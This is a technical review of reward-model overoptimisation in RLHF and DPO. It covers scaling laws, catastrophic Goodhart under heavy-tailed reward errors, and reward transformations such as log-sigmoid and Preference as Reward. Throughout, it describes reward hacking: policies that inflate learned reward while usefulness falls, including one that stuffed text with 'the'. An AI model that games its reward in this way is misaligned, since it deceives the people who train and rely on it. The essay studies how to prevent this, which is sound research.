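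The main drawback of a bounded objective is that it can greatly change the distances between responses. For example, suppose two good responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 2 and 1, and a bad one has a reward of −5. If nearly all opponents are the bad response, both good ones win more than 99.7% of the time, and IPO at β = 0.1 shifts the odds between them by less than 2%. If the opponents are the two good responses in equal numbers, IPO multiplies those odds by 10. DPO's optimum multiplies them by 22,000 in both cases, because under the Bradley-Terry model that optimum doesn't depend on the opponents.

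Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, draw both responses from the current policy, so IPO no longer depends on a fixed set of opponents. They prove that this version of IPO settles at the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy's objective is the probability that its response is preferred, minus a KL penalty, and at the equilibrium neither policy can improve its objective by changing alone.

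Chen, He and colleagues find that a bounded objective can still lead to extreme policies if developers repeat the training and replace the reference policy with the latest model after each round, as some pipelines do. In the two-response example, one round of IPO adds 4.9 to the log-odds, whatever the mix of opponents. Ten rounds add 49, more than the 46 from a single run of DPO to its optimum. Chen, He and colleagues also prove that under strict strong transitivity, the policy eventually gives all its probability to the top response. With circular preferences, the policy can oscillate instead of settling.

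They simulated policies for 3,000 rounds, without training any language models, using 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences over four responses, built from HelpSteer scores. Policies became nearly deterministic as the reference followed the current policy more closely, or as the KL penalty weakened and more opponents came from the current policy. They reached the same qualitative conclusions when they analysed repeated DPO. Partly anchoring each round to the original reference prevents complete collapse in their model. In the two-response example, keeping that reference fixed holds the odds at 134 however many rounds follow.

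## How policy optimisation reaches extreme rewards

In ordinary RLHF, the policy trains on scores for text that no labeller has seen. Suppose it produces an answer that scores 10 above a reference response. Under the logistic link, this implies that 99.995% of people would prefer the new answer, or all but one in 22,000. To confirm this with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 66,000 votes on this pair, with none for the reference response. Careless clicks would make the test fail, because an error rate of 0.1% would produce 22 times as many votes for the reference response as the score implies.

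### How a policy gets there

A policy can reach extreme rewards at ordinary settings of the KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient, and then rescales. If the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, this shifts the distribution up by s²/β without changing its shape, and the KL divergence from the reference is s²/(2β²). With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the average reward rises by 10 and the KL divergence is 50. The reference policy would produce a response scoring at least 10 above its average about once in 10²³ attempts, so a dataset of its responses would contain no rewards near that level.

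Best-of-n sampling is a milder form of optimisation. The system generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 60,000, the divergence is about 10, and on the same normal curve the chosen response scores about 4.3 above average.

### What happens to quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy gains learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. Its choices served as training data for smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing K for the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gain in gold score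 with

√K · (a − b√K) for best-of-n, and √K · (a − b log √K) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given K, although they warn this result may depend on their training settings.

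DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by GPT-4-judged win rates. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

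The finding still holds in 2026, and researchers now have a better account of how it depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is now the standard deviation of true rewards, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one. They state the result for error-free votes and for Bradley-Terry votes. The proof doesn't use the shape of the link, however, so changing the link can't raise this limit.

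With 300,000 comparisons, all of them relevant (p = 1), the limit is 5.2 standard deviations. If true rewards are as spread out as the learned ones, at least 4.8 points of the 10-point gain at β = 0.1 must be error. The theorem assumes that true rewards are normal and independent, so a vote on one response gives no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so they could exceed the limit.

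Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 80.3% for a curve in √M. The results for this proxy therefore show strongly diminishing returns but don't settle the exact formula. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better.

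Drawing the labels from the logistic link changed about a third of them, but the pattern persisted. The formula implies that ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The experiments used neither human votes nor a trained policy, and the best-of-n tests stopped at a divergence of about 8, far below the 50 in the example above.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

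These curves show that quality falls, but they don't explain why a KL penalty fails to prevent it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that how well the penalty protects against this depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of a response and X is the error.

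A distribution is heavy-tailed, by their definition, if

exp(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as it does for power laws. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their central theorem states that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. The proof constructs such a policy:

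1. Pick a very high score t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same.
3. The average reward rises by at least about c, because these responses score more than t and occur with probability c/t.
4. The KL cost is about (c/t) · log((c/t)/P(U > t)). Under a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

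The table gives the approximate KL divergence of this construction for c = 10. The average reward rises by about 20 under the power law and by about 10 under the other two.

| Chance of a score above t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, 1/t² | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| Exponential, exp(−t) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Gaussian-like, exp(−t²/2) | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

Under the power law, a policy can get its extra reward from one response in 100,000 and remain almost identical to the reference policy the rest of the time, but it gains almost nothing in usefulness. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can hardly change if the KL divergence is close to zero. If usefulness V is light-tailed and X makes the learned reward U heavy-tailed, average learned reward can therefore grow without limit while average usefulness hardly changes. They call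 this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem applies to language models because generating a token just adds it to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The reference policy must have a finite average reward, but X and V don't have to be independent.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which might still produce useful responses. They worry more about systems that adjust β to keep the divergence near a target, because they expect usefulness to end up close to zero in those systems.

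To see whether training could produce the effect, they used reinforcement learning on a language model with 1 billion parameters and adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. They treated an existing reward model's score as true usefulness and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The model wrote reasonable text at first, then filled its responses with "the" as its learned reward passed one billion. The error was artificial, and they note that capping the reward would have prevented the result.

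### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's average usefulness grows without limit as β approaches zero. With independence, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so optimisation favours useful responses as well as overrated ones.

The proof needs the tails of U to fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do, a slightly stronger condition than light tails. If U has an exactly exponential tail, exp(U/β) has an infinite average once β is small enough, and no best policy exists.

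Independence matters more in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which usefulness V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of usefulness. Yet the highest total scores come almost entirely from responses with |V| ≤ 1, because only those can have a large error. Average usefulness therefore stops growing as the required score rises. It approaches 1, because a response with V near 1 needs a smaller error to reach that score, although Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.

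Dependence could explain the falling gold scores in 2022. Gao and colleagues show that if the error were independent and normal, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the dataset, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also consider dependence the likely explanation, but say the 2022 reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

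### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They couldn't measure the error directly without knowing true usefulness, so they measured the tail of the score instead. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, although heavy tails in the error and in true usefulness could in principle cancel out.

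The OpenAssistant and Starling reward models each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The OpenAssistant scores were close to normally distributed. The Starling scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the diagnostic plots were ambiguous about whether it was heavier than an exponential. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy, and those scores were roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail.

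A sample of 16,000 gives little information about responses that occur once in a billion, so Kwa and colleagues also used an automated search, designed for attacking chatbots, to look for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence they found scored only 2.24 and had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. If a policy produced it 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be about 13.4 and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, so the sequence is useless for the theorem's construction.

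These results are good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart for these two models with ordinary text. They are weaker evidence about what a strong policy could find, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited response length can't have a heavy-tailed reward, because it has only finitely many responses. In practice, it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach.

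### From disagreement to reward tails

The link function can determine which kind of tail the rewards have, even when people's judgements stay the same. The following derivation doesn't come from any of the cited papers.

Suppose each response to a prompt faces the same fixed opponent, and let q be the share of people who prefer the opponent to a given response. The link F assigns that response a reward difference d such that F(−d) = q. The response therefore has d > x exactly when q < F(−x).

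Now suppose that among the reference policy's responses, the chance that q is below t is about C · t^a for small t, where C and a are positive constants. With a = 1, for example, responses with less than 0.1% disagreement are a tenth as common as those with less than 1%. Then

P(d > x) = P(q < F(−x)) ≈ C · F(−x)^a.

For large x, F(−x) is close to exp(−x) under the logistic link, to exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)) under the probit link, and to 1/(πx) under the Cauchy link. Raising each to the power a gives the tails below. The third column uses the common scale, on which a difference of 1 means a 75% preference, and assumes that q is uniform between 0 and 1.

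| Link | Tail of the reward | Chance of a reward above 10 | When the KL penalty limits the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none above d = 1 | 0 | any β |
| Probit | Gaussian-like, roughly exp(−ax²/2) | 1 in 130 billion | any β |
| Logistic | exponential, exp(−ax) | 1 in 59,000 | only if β > 1/a |
| Cauchy | power law, 1/(πx)^a | 1 in 32 | never |

The last column follows from the maximum of average reward minus the KL penalty, which is β times the logarithm of the reference policy's average of exp(d/β). That average is infinite under the Cauchy link for every β, and under the logistic link when β is at or below 1/a. With a = 1, β = 0.1 is well below that threshold. Real policies have a finite set of responses, so "infinite" here means that the highest-scoring text they can produce, rather than the KL penalty, limits the reward.

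Only the Cauchy link gives a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense. They prove that, with such a tail, a policy can reach arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. This theorem applies to the Cauchy link when a > 1, while for smaller a the reference policy's own average reward is infinite or undefined.

Neither the theorem nor the reassuring result covers the logistic link, whose exponential tail is too light for the first and too heavy for the second. Suppose usefulness is standard normal, the error is independent and exponential with a mean of 1, and a system accepts only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average usefulness of accepted responses approaches 1, so nearly all further gains in reward come from error.

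*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tails with a single parameter θ, where the chance of exceeding x falls like exp(−x^θ). The probit tail has θ = 2 and the logistic tail has θ = 1, while the Cauchy tail is heavier than any in this family. The highest of n scores grows like (log n)^(1/θ), so best-of-n raises scores in proportion to √(log n) under the probit link and log n under the logistic. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores eventually grew roughly in line with √K, which for best-of-n is close to √(log n). This resembles a Gaussian tail more than an exponential one, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

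Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy more than KL does for making a rare response much more common. In the power-law example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 at both thresholds, while the KL divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.00015. But the order-2 divergence also vanishes for power laws in which the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than 1/t². In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept learned reward closer to the gold reward than KL did.

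### What the derivation leaves out

Nobody has measured whether disagreement follows a power law near zero, since this would take tens of thousands of votes on many pairs. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) makes a similar assumption about rewards. It rescales them to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that the chance of a response's reward being within u of the top is about u^(1/κ), with κ estimated separately for each prompt. If the rescaled reward were the share of people who prefer the response to a fixed opponent, this would be the same as assuming a power law for disagreement with exponent a = 1/κ.

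Their method selects responses more cautiously when κ is large, that is, when many responses score close to the maximum. They report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. They call a large κ a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues define that term differently.

The roughly normal Starling scores are some evidence against the assumption. If a logistic reward is normal, the probability of a disagreement rate below t falls faster than any power of t as t approaches zero. Alternatively, the network's scores may not match the disagreement rates the link assigns to them.

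That second possibility is the main limitation of the derivation. The link affects a reward model only through the comparisons in its training data. The model's scores on unfamiliar text depend on how the network extrapolates, and its errors needn't follow the tail of any link. A model trained with the probit link could give an absurdly high score to a strange string of tokens that a model trained with the Cauchy link scores sensibly. The derivation describes the scores that accurate preference data would imply, but reward hacking often exploits text for which there is no such data.

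### How Bradley-Terry training spreads the scores

The spread of scores matters even when their tails are Gaussian. At a fixed β, doubling the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores quadruples both the best policy's gain in learned reward and its KL divergence.

Hong and colleagues' explanation is that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of hidden states vary too much. They tested this by tracking the parts of the score during training. The length of the last layer's weights stayed close to 1, while the distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses kept growing. A loss that pushed the scores further apart gave consistently lower accuracy than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

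This supports a link between widely spread scores and poor generalisation, but the claim about length is less convincing. In the paper's plots for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the hidden states have lengths between about 91 and 93. At a fixed angle to the weights, a 2% change in length changes the score by only 2%, so most of the spread must come from their direction.

Penalising batches whose rewards don't sum to zero helped in policy training. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against each of two reward models, and a separate gold model scored its responses. The gold score stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model but kept improving with the penalised one.

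They also trained policies with 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-corrected win rate was 2.59% before reinforcement learning, 8.41% with the ordinary reward model and 9.02% with the penalised one. The paper's "7% increase" is the relative gain from 8.41% to 9.02%, a difference of 0.6 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. Average answer length fell much more, from 2,180 to 1,337, which suggests that the penalised model gave the policy less reason to write long answers.

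It isn't clear why the penalty works. It is the square of the batch's average reward, so its gradient is the same for every score in the batch and it doesn't directly limit reward differences. This conflicts with the account by Hong and colleagues, who write that the penalty pushes hardest on responses with extreme scores and give a gradient proportional to each response's own reward. Any effect on the spread of scores must come indirectly, through the network's shared parameters.

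The benefit may also depend on the setting. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models that handle images as well as text, tested a similar penalty on the squared sum of rewards, with weights from 0 to 0.1, and left it out of the default training method.

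## Bounding the reward before the policy is trained

Wang et al. and Fu et al. propose compressing the reward model's scores before the policy trains on them, leaving the reward model itself unchanged. Wang et al. use log σ(d) and Fu et al. use σ(d), where d = r − r_ref is the response's score r minus the score r_ref of a reference response to the same prompt.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

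Wang and colleagues start from what the policy should produce and work back to the reward:

1. Call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference response.
2. Aim for a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β).
3. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β), where u is the reward used in training. The two match if u(y) = log P(good | y).
4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(good | y) = σ(r − r_ref), so u(y) = log σ(r − r_ref).

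At β = 1, a developer could get the same policy by drawing responses from the reference policy, asking one person whether each beats the reference response, and keeping those that do. At β = 0.1, the developer would keep only the responses that ten people independently approved.

Only the last step depends on the logistic curve. For another link F, the reward is log F(r − r_ref). If people prefer a response to the reference with probability p, an accurate reward model has r − r_ref = F⁻¹(p), so F cancels F⁻¹ and the policy receives log p under every link. The choice of link therefore does not affect how much reward the policy gains by moving from 99% to 99.9% agreement. This holds only where the votes determine p, and only if the transformation uses the same link used to train the reward model. Applying the logistic function σ to probit scores would turn a 99% preference into 91%.

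The table shows how much the policy gains from improving a response by one unit of d.

| Change in d | Raw reward | log σ(d) | σ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The log-sigmoid reward gives almost full credit for improving a bad answer and almost none for improving an excellent one. The plain sigmoid gives the most credit for improvements near the reference and little for making a terrible answer slightly better. For improvements to excellent answers, the two give nearly the same credit.

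Wang and colleagues tested their version on a small PaLM 2 model. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores among the starting model's responses to each prompt.

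They trained policies at several values of β and compared them at equal KL divergence. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The PaLM 2 result is better evidence, because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller one and may make some of the same mistakes. Policies trained on the raw reward also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a therapist or lawyer.

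Neither half of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting r_ref from the raw reward made no difference, as expected, because r_ref is constant for each prompt. Using log σ(r) without a reference did worse than the raw reward. The reward's offset for each prompt is arbitrary, but it matters once a nonlinear function is applied. If every response to one prompt scores about 6 and every response to another scores about −6, log σ(r) almost erases the differences between responses to the first prompt and leaves those for the second nearly unchanged.

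### Combining several rewards

Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each property. The usual method adds the two scores, so a high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties with one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores add up to 4.39 in both cases, so the policy gets no more reward for the first response than for the second.

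Adding log-sigmoid rewards multiplies the probabilities. The first response gets 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 and the second 0.45 · 0.99 ≈ 0.45, so at β = 1 the best policy raises the odds of the first over the second by a factor of 1.8. The sum is the log probability that a response is good on both properties if the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. Here the first response ranks higher even without independence, because it is good on both properties at least 80% of the time and the second at most 45%.

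Adding plain sigmoid rewards lets a high score on one property compensate more for a low score on the other. A response at 70% on both properties gets 1.40, while the response at 45% and 99% gets 1.44, even though the first response is more likely to be good on both if the judgements are independent (49% against 45%).

In the experiments, a response won if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both with PPO and when the system picked the best of up to 191 responses. It did better even at low KL divergence, where there was little reward hacking, so combining the rewards this way had a benefit beyond reducing reward hacking.

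### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues call their method Preference as Reward (PAR). When there are several reference responses from the starting model, PAR averages σ(r − r_ref) over them. This average is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to one from the starting model. IPO maximises a similar win probability but learns it directly from votes.

In their main experiment, they first trained the language model Gemma2-2B on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset they had filtered to about 33,000 examples. They then trained it with PPO for one pass through the prompts, using β = 0.005 and ten reference responses per prompt. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the results on two public tests. AlpacaEval 2.0 measured length-corrected win rates against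 the starting model, and MT-Bench scored two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Method | Reward given to the policy | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| PAR | average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |
| Min-max scaling | (r − min)/(max − min) | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| WARM | score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
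| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref), with r_ref at the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Raw reward | r | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardising | (r − mean)/s | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipping | r, limited to the mean ± s | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |

The mean, standard deviation s, minimum and maximum are running values, updated during training. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so chance moves a win rate near 70% by about 1.6 points, and PAR's lead over min-max scaling is at best weak evidence that PAR is better. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. One policy trained on the raw reward answered a request for presentation slides with a nearly meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms.

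These figures describe policies at the end of training, after some had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage is giving developers more time to stop training. During a second pass through the data, win rates fell under min-max scaling and WARM but held up under PAR.

The weak KL penalty (β = 0.005) also put some methods at a disadvantage. In the helpfulness experiments by Wang and colleagues, β ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw reward and from 0.02 to 0.14 for the log-sigmoid reward, both far above 0.005. The models and reward scales differ, so the values aren't directly comparable, but the 47.6% is a poor guide to how well a tuned log-sigmoid reward would do.

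### Why clipping failed

Fu and colleagues conclude that the reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. They tested the bound by replacing the raw reward r with min(r, 5), which reduced reward hacking. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

Clipping also limits the reward at any moment, yet it produced the worst MT-Bench score in the table, probably because its limits move with the running mean. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 8 while the standard deviation stays at 1. A response that scores 5 earns the maximum reward at first and the minimum later, so the policy can always gain by scoring above its recent average. Clipping's poor result is therefore not evidence against a fixed ceiling.

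The limits of min-max scaling move too, but it divides the reward by the range of scores seen so far, which has the same effect as raising β. If the scores have ranged over 20 units, β = 0.005 acts like β = 0.1 on the raw reward. Standardising restrains the policy much less because it divides by the standard deviation, which for 33,000 normally distributed scores is only about an eighth of the range. A stronger KL penalty could therefore explain much of min-max scaling's success, and a comparison at a single β can't rule out that it also explains part of PAR's.

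How tightly a bound on the reward limits the policy depends on β. If the reward varies by at most B, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(B/β), so its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed B/β. For PAR, B is 1, so the limit at β = 0.1 is 10, compared with a divergence of 50 for normally distributed raw scores with a standard deviation of 1. The main experiment used a β of 0.005, which gives a limit of 200. That is too loose to explain why PAR avoided reward hacking.

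Another advantage of PAR over clipping is centring. The policy starts out similar to the reference policy, so d is usually near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Without centring, a prompt whose responses all score about 6 would start where the curve is 100 times flatter. Fu and colleagues found that centred curves consistently did better than uncentred ones, and that one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

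The position of the plateau also matters. Fu and colleagues tried σ(3(d − 3)), which has the same limits as PAR but stays almost flat until d approaches 2. The policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. Most of this curve's increase comes as d rises from 2 to 4, where the reward model predicts that 88% to 98% of people prefer the new response. In the paper's tests, the model's predicted preferences tracked the judge's win rates only up to about 80%. PAR also rewards unreliable scores, since two-fifths of the reward it can add above a 50% prediction comes from predictions beyond 80%. But under PAR, each further unit of d adds less reward.

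The last proposed advantage concerns the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Large and changing rewards are hard to predict, and bad predictions misdirect the policy's updates. Fu and colleagues prove that if every step's reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to be informative. The variance of a single final reward between 0 and 1, excluding the KL penalty, is at most 1/4, but this is also true of min-max scaling. The training curves are better evidence, showing that the critic's errors were smaller and steadier under PAR than under the raw reward.

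### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the raw reward on four base models, using Anthropic's helpfulness conversations and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, the raw reward led to reward hacking on Gemma2-2B and collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR remained stable on all three. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward. Two of the authors also judged 200 pairs and preferred the PAR policy's response 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

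PAR made less difference under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward ended slightly higher than PAR, at 84% versus 81%. Ordinary DPO reached 74% on Llama3.1-8B, better than either GRPO policy.

Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for their critic-based explanation. But GRPO also partly undoes the transformation, because it samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose five responses have d = 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Their PAR rewards differ by less than 0.003, but after GRPO's rescaling they run from −1.9 to 0.8, compared with −1.4 to 1.4 for the raw reward. The plateau's restraint is nearly gone, so the results can't show how much of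 PAR's benefit under PPO comes from the critic.

An independent test also found a small effect. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3 models using GRPO on Anthropic's conversations, with Qwen-MAX as the judge. PAR raised the average score from 0.835 to 0.849 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.867 to 0.876 on the 4-billion-parameter one. On mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, accuracy changed from 39.8% to 39.3% and from 54.8% to 55.0%. Those differences are probably noise, because PAR should have almost no effect when there are only two possible rewards. GRPO's rescaling gives the same result whatever the two values are, as long as correct answers get the higher one.

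### Ranks and thresholds

Some bounded rewards depend only on how the reward model orders responses. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with its rank, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, and estimates this from 100 sampled responses. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ranks unchanged, so two links that put the responses in the same order give the policy the same reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same quantity, and the training objective in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) also depends only on ranks.

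If no two responses have equal scores, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model. The best policy's behaviour then depends only on β. At β = 0.1, it beats the reference policy 90% of the time by the reward model's scores, at a KL divergence of 1.3. In experiments with PaLM 2, Balashankar and colleagues found that using ranks gave better trade-offs between win rate and divergence than IPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, and roughly equal ones on summarisation. Using ranks worked about as well as GRPO.

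Ranks, however, discard the strength of preferences. If a user asks for the capital of France and every response is correct, tiny differences in wording still spread the ranks from 0 to 1, whereas PAR would give them all about 0.5.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which bounded reward would be best if the reward model were exactly right. They prove that the best one is a step function, which gives 0 to responses below a threshold and the maximum B to those above it. For each prompt, the threshold equals the average true reward of the resulting policy. A step function is very sensitive to small errors near the threshold, so in practice they use the smoother B · σ(α(r − m)), where m is the threshold and α sets the steepness. This is PAR with a different reference point and adjustable height and slope.

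They applied it while a fixed language model generated text, without any policy training. In one test, they increased the strength of the reward until GPT-4 rated the uncapped method better than or equal to the unmodified model less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this decline. But a cap also removed useful distinctions. In one comparison on questions from Reddit, the average score was 3.10 without a cap, 2.96 with one and 3.37 with the smooth threshold. The same reward model guided the text and scored it, so this comparison can't detect reward hacking. GPT-4 rated the smooth method better than or equal to the uncapped one in about 67% of pairs, but that figure counts every tie as a success.

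### What no increasing transformation can do

Suppose the congratulatory answer about the sky scores 9, a better answer scores 3, and the reference scores 0. Any increasing transformation still ranks the congratulatory answer first, so a system that generates both answers and keeps the higher-scoring one will choose it with or without the transformation. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the congratulatory answer against the better one by about 10²⁶ under the raw reward and by 1.6 under PAR, which still favors the worse answer, but by much less. At β = 0.005, even PAR multiplies the odds by about 13,000.

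*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much can depend on the order of responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response it scored highest achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Rescaling could make the scores more comparable across prompts, but it couldn't raise that 21%. A hard cap could lower it by creating ties between responses that the scores had correctly ranked.

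The corruption tests by Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this limit. They corrupted some rewards in each group of responses by giving below-average responses the group's highest reward and above-average responses its lowest. With 10% of rewards corrupted, the average score on the original reward model fell from 0.0839 to 0.0808 for ordinary GRPO and from 0.0841 to 0.0814 with PAR. The score fell slightly less with PAR, but PAR couldn't restore the correct order.

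A transformation can still change which prompts the policy improves on most. All prompts share one network, so an update that helps with one prompt can hurt another. The log-sigmoid reward puts more weight on prompts where the policy does badly, while PAR puts more weight on those where the policy is close to the reference.

Bounding the reward also changes how much risk the policy learns to take. Suppose a cautious answer to a hard question reliably has d = −3, while an ambitious attempt is equally likely to have d = 0 or d = −6. The raw reward averages −3 either way. The log-sigmoid reward is higher for the cautious answer, at −3.05 against −3.35. The PAR reward is much higher for the ambitious attempt, at 0.25 against 0.05, because it measures only the chance of beating the reference. PAR therefore suits a developer who wants to win comparisons, but it is a poor choice if an answer at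 −6 could hurt someone.

Correcting the order of responses requires a different reward model or more information about the responses. Adding transformed rewards from several models can change the order, because each model contributes its own ranking. WARM, which can also change the order, reached 60.7% in the main experiment by Fu and colleagues. Two other methods that change the reward model, one separating length from quality and one penalising large scores, ended at 0%, so a method that can correct the ranking does not necessarily produce a better policy.

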